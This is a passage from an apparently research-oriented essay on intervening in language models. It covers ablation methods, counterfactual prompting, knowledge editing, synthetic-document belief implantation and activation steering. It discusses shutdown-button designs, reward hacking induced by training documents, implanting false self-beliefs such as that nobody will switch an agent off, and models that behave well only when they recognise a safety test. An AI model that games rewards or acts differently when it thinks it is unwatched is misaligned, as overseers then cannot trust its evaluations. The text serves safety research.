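| Two subagents | No, unless outside bets give it a reason | No, with the same exception | Successors yes, button no | Bad bets, possible vetoes |
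| Safely interruptible learning | No, if a stop only overrides actions | No | No | Ignores time lost to interruptions |
| POST | Won't pay merely to make one less likely | Can do so after bad luck | Not required | Gives up gains from a longer life |

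## Setting internal variables to zero in neural networks

Shutdown button designs assume that someone can identify a variable inside the agent and set it to 0. Researchers who study trained neural networks routinely do this for a different purpose, and their experiments show how an intervention can mislead even when nobody disputes the causal diagram.

A neural network consists of many simple units arranged in layers. An *activation* is the number a unit produces for a particular input, such as a sentence, and later units use it to compute their own. In *ablation*, researchers replace a component's activation while the network is running and see how the output changes, to find out what the component contributes. The component may be a single unit or something larger, such as an *attention head*, which moves information from one word to another.

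Ablation is an intervention in Pearl's sense. The input serves as the background conditions, each activation has an equation, and the researcher replaces one equation with a chosen value. The juror couldn't tell which way the arrow between the gang and the brawl ran, but the network's program determines the direction of every arrow, so the researcher only has to choose the value.

### Why zero is not neutral

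Suppose a unit's activation a is 4 on half of the inputs and 6 on the other half. Two later units take a as input. The first outputs max(0, a − 5), which is 0 when a is 4 and 1 when a is 6. The second outputs max(0, 3 − a), which is always 0 in normal use. The network's output is twice the sum of the two, so it is 0 when a is 4 and 2 when a is 6.

Setting a to 0 makes the previously inactive second unit produce 3, and the network outputs 6, three times its normal maximum. Training never corrected this response because a was never near 0. The researcher meant to remove a signal but instead sent a very strong one. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes zero as "an arbitrary value to the model" for this reason.

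Researchers commonly choose among four replacements:

- *Zero ablation* sets the activation to 0. It assumes that 0 amounts to no signal, which is true of some units but not of this one.
- *Mean ablation* uses the average activation over a set of reference inputs. It assumes that the set is suitable and the average neutral, although the average may never occur in practice (here it is 5).
- *Resample ablation* uses the component's activation on another input, drawn at random. The value is realistic by itself, but the method assumes that it won't clash with what the rest of the network has computed from the present input.
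- *Optimal ablation* uses the constant that keeps the network's output closest to the original, on average over some task. It assumes that the least damaging constant is also the least misleading one.

| Replacement | Value of a | Output | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 6 | 26 |
| Mean | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Resample | 4 or 6 | 0 or 2 | 2 |
| Optimal | 5.5 | 1 | 1 |

### Deleting information and supplying false information

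*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) introduced the fourth method and explained why the others do more damage. A replacement can disrupt the network in two ways. *Deletion* removes information about the input that later components depend on. *Spoofing* supplies false information, so the network may process the input as if it were a different one. If the false information contradicts what other components still carry, the network may also process the input in a way it never processed anything during training.

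All four methods delete the same information, because each replaces the variable's value with one that is independent of the input. Resampling amounts to picking a constant at random, so its average damage can't be lower than that of the best constant. Any damage a method does beyond that of optimal ablation must therefore come from spoofing. In the toy network, this excess is 25 of zero ablation's total damage of 26. Optimal ablation may still include some spoofing, since there may be no constant that conveys nothing to later components.

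Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". They ablated one component at a time and measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original ones. For the median component, optimal ablation moved the predictions 11.1% as far as zero ablation did, 17.7% as far as resampling and 33.0% as far as mean ablation. Most of the change from setting a typical component to zero therefore came from false information.

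*Counterfactual ablation* replaces a component's activation with the one from a closely matched sentence that uses different names. This keeps most of the context intact and so causes less confusion, but somebody has to invent suitable pairs of sentences for every task. Among the methods compared with it, optimal ablation ranked the components most similarly (a rank correlation of 0.907), followed by mean and resample ablation (about 0.83) and zero ablation (0.590).

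The choice of replacement also changed which explanations of the model looked good. A *circuit* is a small part of a network that is supposed to be enough to perform a task, and researchers test it by ablating everything else. Earlier researchers had identified a circuit for the names task by hand. Under the other ablation methods, a computer search found smaller circuits with about 85% less error than the hand-made one. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less error, so the hand-made circuit no longer looked poor.

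Optimal ablation is also limited, because it measures only the information about the input that a component passes to the rest of the network. If a component outputs 5 on every input, the best constant replacement is 5, so the measured damage is zero, even if the network would stop working without that 5.

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, adopted optimal ablation, starting the constant at the mean and adjusting it in up to 1,000 small steps. Simpler methods are still common. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses mean ablation but repeats the objections to it, including that it removes variation the model may rely on. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses zero ablation and repeats its main experiments with mean ablation.

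Sometimes the choice of replacement value makes no difference. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies a model that learns from examples to make every sum one too high. When the researchers ablated the heads responsible, the model's accuracy on the altered sums fell to 0% and its accuracy on ordinary sums rose to 100%, whether they used zero, the mean or a value specific to each sum. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), however, zero ablation was harsher than mean ablation and gave more variable results. A conclusion is therefore safer if it holds for several replacement values than if it has been tested only with zero.

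A scale proposed by Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, shows why the results vary. They took pairs of statements that differ in a single fact, one true and one false, and asked language models for a verdict. If a unit's activation is a on one statement and a′ on its partner, then replacing a by v gives a *dose* of

λ = (a + a′ − 2v) / (a′ − a)

A dose of 1 changes nothing, 0 is neutral between the two statements, and −1 gives the unit the value it has on the partner. If the two activations are 4 and 6, setting the unit to 0 gives a dose of 5 when its proper value is 4 and −5 when it is 6. In both cases the later units receive an exaggerated version of the 4. Mean ablation is neutral on average if the reference set is balanced, but Ahmad and colleagues found doses as large as 5.1 for individual pairs. Resampling gives a dose of about 1 or about −1, depending on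 which kind of statement is drawn.

### States the network never reaches in normal use

Replacing some of a network's internal values can produce an unnatural state even when each value is ordinary on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this geometrically in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the normal states of two units, for one kind of input, fill a disc of radius 1 centred at (0, 0). The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. This can happen with any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes.

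Grant and colleagues also tested three popular methods of intervening on networks and found that all three produced states further from normal states than normal states typically are from each other. They add that this doesn't make the methods invalid.

Whether an unnatural state matters depends on the claim being made. If the unnatural part lies in a direction that later layers don't use, it can't affect the output, so a claim about what the network does is safe, though a claim about what happens inside those layers may not be. The dangerous cases involve what Grant and colleagues call *hidden pathways*, parts of the network that stay inactive on normal inputs and become active only because of the intervention. The second unit in the toy network is an example.

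The researchers give an example of a small network that sorts inputs into classes A and B. A positive score means A, and inputs of class B score 0. The researchers compute the average difference between the internal states of the two classes and add it to the states of two B inputs. The network now classifies both as A, with scores of 0.5 and 0.25. But the whole score of 0.5 comes from a unit that is inactive for every normal input of either class, and the effect disappears when the altered state is moved back into the range of normal A states. The changed scores therefore don't show that the researchers have found the direction in which the network represents the classes.

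The damage can also go unnoticed. In an extended version of the example, another number describes the context, and a high enough value leads to a third class, C. In the original network this never happens below 1, but in the altered network it happens above 0.75. A researcher who tested only contexts below 0.75 would find nothing wrong. The effects of the flipped variable in the example of the president's death also depended on context, in that case where the AI was.

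Optimal ablation doesn't rule out hidden pathways. In the toy network, setting a to 2.5 also gives an output of 1, so it does as well as 5.5, but only by activating the normally inactive unit. Li and Janson start their search from the mean, which should make such a solution less likely.

Researchers have tried several safeguards. Grant and colleagues add a penalty for straying from normal states when they train an intervention. In an artificial test, this cut the distance from normal states from 0.032 to 0.007 with no loss of accuracy, and interventions that strayed less also worked better on classes outside their training. The penalty doesn't rule out hidden pathways, and the researchers have no general way to tell which deviations are harmful. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, flags any activation more than two standard deviations from normal and classifies it as harmless if its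 effect is less than a tenth of the original difference. This test is convenient but could miss a hidden change of the second kind, which would also have a small effect in one context.

Another safeguard is to compare an ablation with arbitrary damage. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) examines how much of an effect would follow from any disturbance of the same size in the same place. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) compares each ablated group of heads with five random groups of the same size, spread over the same layers. Such controls can weaken the case that particular heads are special. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) zeroed heads in GPT-2 small that had seemed important for copying text. These heads mattered more for copying than for arithmetic, but random heads would have shown as large a gap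 about 8% of the time, and about 27% of the time in a larger repeat.

### When other components compensate

False information makes a component look more important than it is, while compensation by later layers can make it look less important. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, a later layer made up for part of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that encourages redundancy by switching off units at random during training. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports similar compensation when many of the individual attention heads in later layers are ablated, though it rarely makes up the whole loss.

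*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for GPT-2 small on the task with the names. Three heads do much of the copying of the right name to the output. Removing them reduces the margin by which the right name beats the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29. This small drop understates their importance, because eight backup heads roughly triple their contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. If the backups are held at their original outputs, the margin falls by a further 0.57. Removing all eleven heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

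Compensation hides the backups as well as the three main heads. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can be indistinguishable from a useless component when researchers examine the intact network one component at a time. They therefore measure every head twice, with the three main heads present and with them removed, and look for heads whose importance grows. This method ranks a real backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact network.

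Ahmad and colleagues think that a component can look like a "backup" without changing its behaviour when another component fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one component adds 10 to the score for the right answer, and a later component always subtracts 30% of whatever the first one adds. The total is 7. If a researcher neutralises the first component, the second subtracts nothing, so the score falls by 7 rather than 10. The second component seems to have made up for 3 points of the loss, but it is following the same rule as before.

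To test this, they changed the dose in steps. A component that switches on only past a threshold should stay flat up to that point and then rise, while a counterweight that is always active should respond linearly. In four language models, 68 of the 81 components they examined responded reliably, and 52 of those were counterweights. Straight lines fitted at three doses predicted the response at two others fairly well. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the name-prediction task behaved the same way. *Copy Suppression* (2023) had already traced 39% of the compensation in that task to two heads that normally work against the predicted name.

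The counterweight explanation is attractive because it is simple and makes predictions. It also fits Gong and colleagues' finding that the backups respond more strongly as more of the main heads are removed. But Ahmad and colleagues tested mainly true-or-false verdicts, measured at a single word, and they accept that components that activate only after an ablation may exist elsewhere.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out that the measured effect of setting a component to zero comes partly from the component and partly from the rest of the network. It gives a parallel from zebra finches. Briefly silencing one region of a finch's brain disrupts its song at once, but a finch that loses the region permanently recovers its song. The brief silencing also upsets other circuits that had been relying on the region's signals, so the disruption overstates what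 the region itself does.

Researchers normally test a network immediately after the ablation, without further training to let it recover. They could instead train a new network without the component. The choice between these post-policy and pre-policy interventions can reverse a conclusion. *Beyond receptive fields* (2026) cites earlier work in which retraining networks without the supposedly important features overturned the ranking of the methods used to identify them.

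A modest drop after an ablation is therefore hard to interpret. The component may contribute little, it may contribute a lot while other components compensate for its loss, or the drop may come mostly from false information. Optimal ablation reduces only the last problem. Later components still respond to the constant it substitutes, so the small drops it measures may understate what a component normally does.

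### How far this resembles an agent's world model

Setting an activation to zero in a neural network raises some of the same difficulties as setting X to 0 in an agent's world model. In both cases, the intervention leaves in place the variable's causes and everything else computed from the real input. The network may still have the true information in many other places, just as the AI that was forbidden to consider the president's death could still read about it in the news. If the altered value conflicts with the rest, the results may be strange, but garbled output does not necessarily mean that the network is trying to explain the conflict.

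Researchers ablate an attention head to learn what it does, and they can discard the damaged network afterwards. But an agent's designers want the agent to keep behaving well with X set to 0, so they would have to consider every hidden pathway in every context the agent might meet.

The most important weakness in the analogy with causal models is that an activation need not correspond to any one belief. In a causal model, X = 0 has a specific meaning, such as that nobody read the message or that nobody pressed the button. In a network, 0 is only a number on a scale produced by training, and a single unit may help represent many things. Grant and colleagues note that one can unify many methods of replacing activations by assuming that the basic units of representation are *subspaces*, sets of directions that may involve many neurons, rather than individual neurons. Even if that is right, researchers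 still have to find the subspace for a given belief and show that the network uses it as expected.

Ahmad and colleagues found that one or two neurons in each model carry 53% to 57% of the total effect on true-or-false judgements, which makes these judgements a very favourable case for setting an internal variable. But when they gave those neurons the values from the opposite statement, the models on average still leaned towards the right answer, because the rest of the information about whether the statement was true reached the output by other routes.

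## Changing what a language model believes or supposes

Some ways to make a language model reason from a changed fact are broader than replacing the values of a few neurons. A user can state the supposition in the prompt, a developer can train the model to store a different fact, or a researcher can alter a whole pattern of activations while the model runs.

The theory suggests that giving a model a false belief can go wrong in two ways. The model may invent explanations for everything that contradicts the belief, like the AI that had to believe the president was dead. Or it may repeat the belief when asked but keep using the old fact everywhere else. Armstrong warns about this second failure when he says that anyone who changes one probability must keep the related ones consistent with it.

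### Stating the supposition in the prompt

If Paris were in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand? Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, use this question to separate two skills. To answer "Italy", a model has to set aside what it learned about where Paris is, but still remember that the tower is in Paris. (This treats the supposition as an intervention. Someone who backtracks might reply that an Italian Paris would never have hired Gustave Eiffel.)

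Researchers tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 on yes-or-no questions about causes, where guessing would be right half the time. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on 160 worked examples.

| Premise | Example | Accuracy without fine-tuning | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with stored knowledge | Rain causes flooding. Does rain damage infrastructure? | 90% to 100% | 90% to 100% |
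| Adds something new | Rain makes Timmy eat vegetables. Does rain improve his health? | 60% to 75% | about 90% |
| Contradicts stored knowledge | Rain makes deserts expand. Does rain help cacti grow? | near 50% | slightly better |
| Irrelevant | Fatty food causes heart attacks. Does rain cause flooding? | high, GPT-5 nearly perfect | high |

When the premise contradicted what the models had learned, their answers sometimes followed the premise and sometimes followed what they had learned. Some of these errors may be due to ambiguous questions. A model that answers that rain wouldn't help cacti may have ignored the premise, or it may have kept the fact that too much water kills a cactus, since the premise doesn't specify which fact to give up. Fine-tuning could also make a model worse at recalling ordinary facts.

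In *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025) built logic puzzles from nested categories such as Siamese cats, cats and felines. Half the time they reversed the order, so a puzzle might state that all cats are Siamese, and a conclusion could follow from the premises and still be false. They tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, on these puzzles and five existing sets of problems, with instructions to reason only from the premises. On average, the models were right 72% of the time when the problem fitted what they had learned and 58% when it conflicted. Longer chains of reasoning did not widen the gap much, but it exceeded 30 percentage points for two forms of argument that involve negation, such as "A or B, and not A, therefore B".

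When the prompt made the model answer whether the statement in question was true in reality before solving the puzzle, the gap halved to 7 points and overall accuracy rose by 4 points. This is a little like Holtman's separation of the learned model from the planning world. A model that has already stated the truth seems less likely to use it by mistake in the argument.

These tests describe the alternative situation in full. A structural counterfactual also requires Pearl's abduction step, inferring the hidden conditions. Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Counterfactuals*, argue that earlier tests mostly skipped this step and so measured only reasoning about interventions. Their own tests use short computer programs with a hidden number. In one program, the hidden number r is a whole number from 2 to 8, and the output depends on r and an input x:

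- x + r, if x is above 15 and r is below 5
- r × x, if x is above 15 and r is 5 or more
- r − x, if x is 15 or less

Suppose the program returned −6 with x = 10, and the model has to work out what it would have returned with x = 20. The output shows that r was 4, so the answer is 24. A model that ignores the −6 can't choose between seven possible answers, from 22 to 160. In the interventional version, the researchers reveal r, so the model only has to work through the program with the new input. For models such as o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, accuracy fell by 25% to 40% from the interventional version to the counterfactual one, and the usual mistake was inferring r incorrectly.

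Training can improve counterfactual reasoning. Small models that learned from a stronger model's worked solutions got better at programs like those in their training, but not at programs with a new structure or at word problems. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers, helped with both and multiplied accuracy on the programs by 1.5 to 2.

Language models can reason worse about unfamiliar facts even when the prompt contains everything they need. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, such as the Apollo programme, and replaced the names, dates and numbers with invented ones. Nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered questions about both versions. When the answer depended on the replaced details, all nine reasoned significantly worse about the invented version. The largest drop, for one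 small model on one type of question, was 15.7%.

When the models got an invented version wrong, they rarely gave the real fact, so familiarity must help in some less direct way than letting them recall the answer without reasoning. To keep each invented text consistent, the researchers wrote rules, for instance that the dead and injured must add up to the total and that events must stay in order. Each text was only the introduction to an encyclopedia article, but it took about two hours to prepare, including the questions and checks.

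Nobody could write a complete set of such rules for a question like "What if smartphones had never been widely adopted?" In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) collected 220 open questions like this and scored models' explanations instead of the outcomes. A separate model, GPT-5.4, broke each answer into causal links, checked whether the answer supported each link, and graded the whole answer against a list of requirements for that question. GPT-5.5 scored highest of the six models tested, with 64.62 out of 100. Claude Opus 4.7 came second with 59.11, and the lowest score was 51.99.

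*Better Think Thrice* (2026) describes two difficulties in answering counterfactual questions: recognising that the situation has changed, and then reasoning coherently within it. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that models now have more trouble with the second. Among answers that scored below 60, between 14.5% (for GPT-5.5) and 38.8% drifted away from the premise, depending on the model, while between 49.3% and 70.3% had gaps in the causal chain. The judge model comes from the same company as the top-scoring model, so the scores call for some caution, although their correlation with human ratings was 0.83. The scores also can't establish whether an answer describes the right alternative world, since nobody knows what would have happened in it.

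The common failure with prompts is isolation, in which the model starts from the premise but, a step or two later, either returns to the old facts or loses track of the reasoning. A prompt does not change the model's stored knowledge.

### Editing a single stored fact

*Knowledge editing* changes a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so the new fact persists from one conversation to the next. If an edit places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model should also change its answers about which river is nearby and which airport a visitor should fly to. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, called these further changes *ripple effects* and built a set of tests for them. They found that prominent editing methods often changed the edited fact without making the related changes, as the consistency argument predicts.

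Edits can also change facts that they should leave alone. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) proposes that ripple effects come mainly from correlations in the model's internal representations, which needn't match what people consider related. If that is right, an edit can fail to update a related fact and still change an unrelated one that the model represents similarly.

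Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried a newer editing method, AlphaEdit, on whole stories instead of single facts. The method needs short statements that link a subject to an object. One of their false facts was that a 2022 amendment on abortion in Kansas passed by 52% to 48%. A statement such as "the amendment passed by 52% to 48%" doesn't identify the amendment, so the model can't connect it with the rest of the story. But if the statement includes more context, the method attaches the new fact to that context as well as to the subject, because the model's internal state at the end of the subject reflects everything that came before it. The edited models often picked up one aspect of a story without forming a coherent belief. Using many rewordings of each claim didn't reliably help.

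### Training on documents from an invented world

Slocum and colleagues had much more success with *synthetic document fine-tuning*, building on work that Anthropic researchers had published earlier in 2025. It has three steps:

1. Write several paragraphs about a world in which the false fact is true, including its background, the reasons for it and its consequences.
2. Have a language model write about 40,000 varied documents set in that world, such as news articles, academic papers and textbook passages.
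3. Train the target model on these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

The first step settles which alternative world the designers mean. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, for example, the length of the year might change, or something might keep it the same. The description can specify which, so that the documents don't contradict one another. Writing the documents for one fact costs about $80.

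The researchers implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta. They compared document training with AlphaEdit and with prompting, for which Claude wrote 20 persuasive prompts per fact and they kept the best. To find out how deep each belief went, they used several kinds of test:

- *Generality.* One false fact was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The model might have to program a smart oven, or estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment, which depends on how long ovens last at that heat.
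- *Resistance.* The researchers told the model that it had been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that supported the false fact, and had another model argue against the fact for four turns.
- *Internal signs.* They trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to tell true statements from false ones, and applied them to the implanted facts.

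Prompting the model and training it on documents both led it to use the false fact in related tasks, while AlphaEdit mostly failed to do so. When challenged, prompted models often gave up the claim, but models trained on documents usually defended it. Telling the model to *pretend* that the claim was true worked only until the researchers asked it to examine its own reasoning.

This result might suit designers who want an agent to act on a supposition without believing it, since the prompted model evidently still had the true fact available. But a prompted supposition is far less reliable than effective disbelief, because anyone who argues with the model may get it to drop the supposition.

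How well the documents worked depended on how plausible the false fact was to begin with:

| Type of fact | Example | Held up when challenged | Escaped the strictest probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | yes | all |
| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson refused to join LIV Golf in 2022 | usually | 3 out of 5 |
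| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | usually | none |
| Glaring falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | often not | none |

The probability that the original model assigned to the false answer predicted success fairly well, accounting for about 60% of the variation on most measures. Implanting a belief usually took between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and glaring falsehoods needed more. Unlike a zero prior, which works equally well on any claim, an implanted belief has to compete with everything else the model has learned.

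The internal signs are harder to interpret. After both prompting and document training, ordinary probes trained on general knowledge mostly classified the false fact as true and the original as false. Because prompted models abandon the claim so easily, this result can't establish belief by itself. For the last column of the table, Slocum and colleagues put 20 false facts and 20 true ones into a smaller model and searched its activations for any single direction that separated true from false.

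These stricter probes flagged most of the false facts, but that doesn't prove the model internally disbelieved them. When the researchers analyzed one of the probes, they found it responded partly to hypothetical scenarios and partly to how normal a statement seemed. The synthetic documents also used words of surprise more often than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may have detected the style of the training documents.

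Thinking for longer made almost no difference. The researchers implanted six false facts in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, and it rarely rejected them even when allowed to think for up to about 1,200 tokens (word fragments). The Kennedy denier's forecasts did improve as it investigated, but it was collecting new evidence. A model that only thinks for longer can draw only on what it has already learned, including what it learned from the 40,000 documents that support the false fact.

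### How far an implanted belief spreads

Document training produced much more of the spread that Cohen and colleagues had looked for. Some models that had learned the false law of gravity changed their estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. The spread depended heavily on the variety of the documents. A model trained on 40,000 paraphrases of the same description answered direct questions about the false fact just as well, but used the fact much less in indirect reasoning. A developer who tested only direct questions would not see the difference.

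The prediction about invented explanations is partly correct. In debates, the trained models often tried to convert their opponents and cited supporting details. In one transcript, Qwen acknowledged that 350°F is common advice for cakes but still chose 450°F. However, the models didn't have to invent most of their explanations, because the training material supplied them. One sample conversation, from a variant of the method that trains on chats, includes the claim that the higher temperature gives a perfect dark crust and caramelises the flavours.

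The AI that had to believe the president was dead received only that false belief, with no supporting context. Synthetic documents supply a context in which the false fact makes sense, so the model has less need to invent a conspiracy to explain it. This makes the alternative world more consistent, but it also moves it further from the true one, because the developers have to implant many other falsehoods along with the one they wanted.

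Glaring falsehoods can instead leave a model inconsistent. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems and make estimates about distant planets, but correctly identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. So one experiment can show both a false belief spreading to related questions and the model rejecting that belief when asked a different type of question.

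Training a model on a false fact can also make it bring up the subject where it isn't relevant, which has little to do with inference. One model was trained on the false claim that an expert panel had unanimously backed Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, because of impressive trial results. Asked what to consider when choosing a career in healthcare policy, it mentioned treatments such as Relyvrio. Slocum and colleagues found that models trained only on synthetic documents brought up the implanted subject far more often than the original model did. When told that they had recently learned something *true* and asked to identify it, these models named the false fact about as often as when told that they had learned something false, because the subject had become too prominent. Mixing in ordinary web pages reduced this effect, as did starting each synthetic document with a marker, which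 taught the model to raise the subject mainly after that marker.

The changed fact can also be about the model itself. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discuss Claude's tendency to *reward hack* (exploit flaws in how a task is scored). The documents didn't demonstrate reward hacking, but training on them could make the models do more or less of it. They describe this work as preliminary. If the result holds up, training an agent on documents that give it a false belief about itself, such as that nobody will ever switch it off, may change its behavior as well as its predictions, because it may start to act like the agents in the documents.

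A topic's distance from the training data can reduce the side effects of fine-tuning, but does not reliably prevent them. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that when researchers trained models on liberal or conservative conversations, the models' views shifted less on questions further from the training topics. The training still affected the models' behavior on a separate test of gender bias.

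### Altering a representation while the model runs

A researcher can also change the activations during a single run without changing the weights. *Steering*, unlike ablation, adds or subtracts a direction, which is a pattern across many activations that the researcher associates with some idea.

Slocum and colleagues used steering to study how document training had changed a small model, Qwen3-1.7B. They compared the average activations of the original and trained models on ordinary web text unrelated to the implanted fact. The difference still contained much information about the fact. When they added more of this difference to the trained model's activations, the model began to write text that resembled its training documents. The difference therefore carried the documents' subject and style as well as whatever belief they had produced, so steering with it could not change the belief alone.

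The same limitation matters for a more practical use of steering. A model that recognises a safety test may behave well because it is being tested. Let X = 1 if the model treats its situation as a test and X = 0 otherwise. To check for this, developers can look for the direction that represents this recognition, suppress it, and rerun the test to see whether the model behaves worse.

If it does, the recognition is only one possible cause, so the developers need a random control, as with ablation. Suppose a model does something harmful in 2 of 200 runs, and in 16 of 200 once the developers suppress the direction. When they repeat the test with random directions of the same size, they get 10 harmful runs. If the effects simply add up, general disruption accounts for 8 of the 14 extra cases, and at most 6 are due to what the direction represents.

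Even those 6 might not come from the model recognizing a test. One direction can easily combine several ideas, as the truth probe that also responded to hypothetical scenarios and to normality shows. A direction for "this is a test" might also carry "this is fiction" or "somebody is trying to trick me". A model that has lost its suspicion of tricks could do something harmful because it has become gullible rather than because it believes nobody is watching.

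Unchanged behaviour would also prove little, because the clues remain in the prompt. The model can still work out that it is in a test from an implausible company name or a suspiciously convenient password.

The developers ultimately want to know how the model will behave in ordinary use, and suppression answers a somewhat different question. It estimates

P(harm | test scenario, do(X = 0))

while what they care about is closer to

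P(harm | ordinary use, X = 0)

In ordinary use, a model usually has X = 0 because nothing around it resembles a test. Suppression removes only the model's recognition of the test, so its surroundings still resemble one. The probability under suppression could be higher than in ordinary use, because test designers include many temptations that ordinary work seldom offers. It could also be lower, because real work lasts longer and gives the model opportunities that nobody thought to include in the test.
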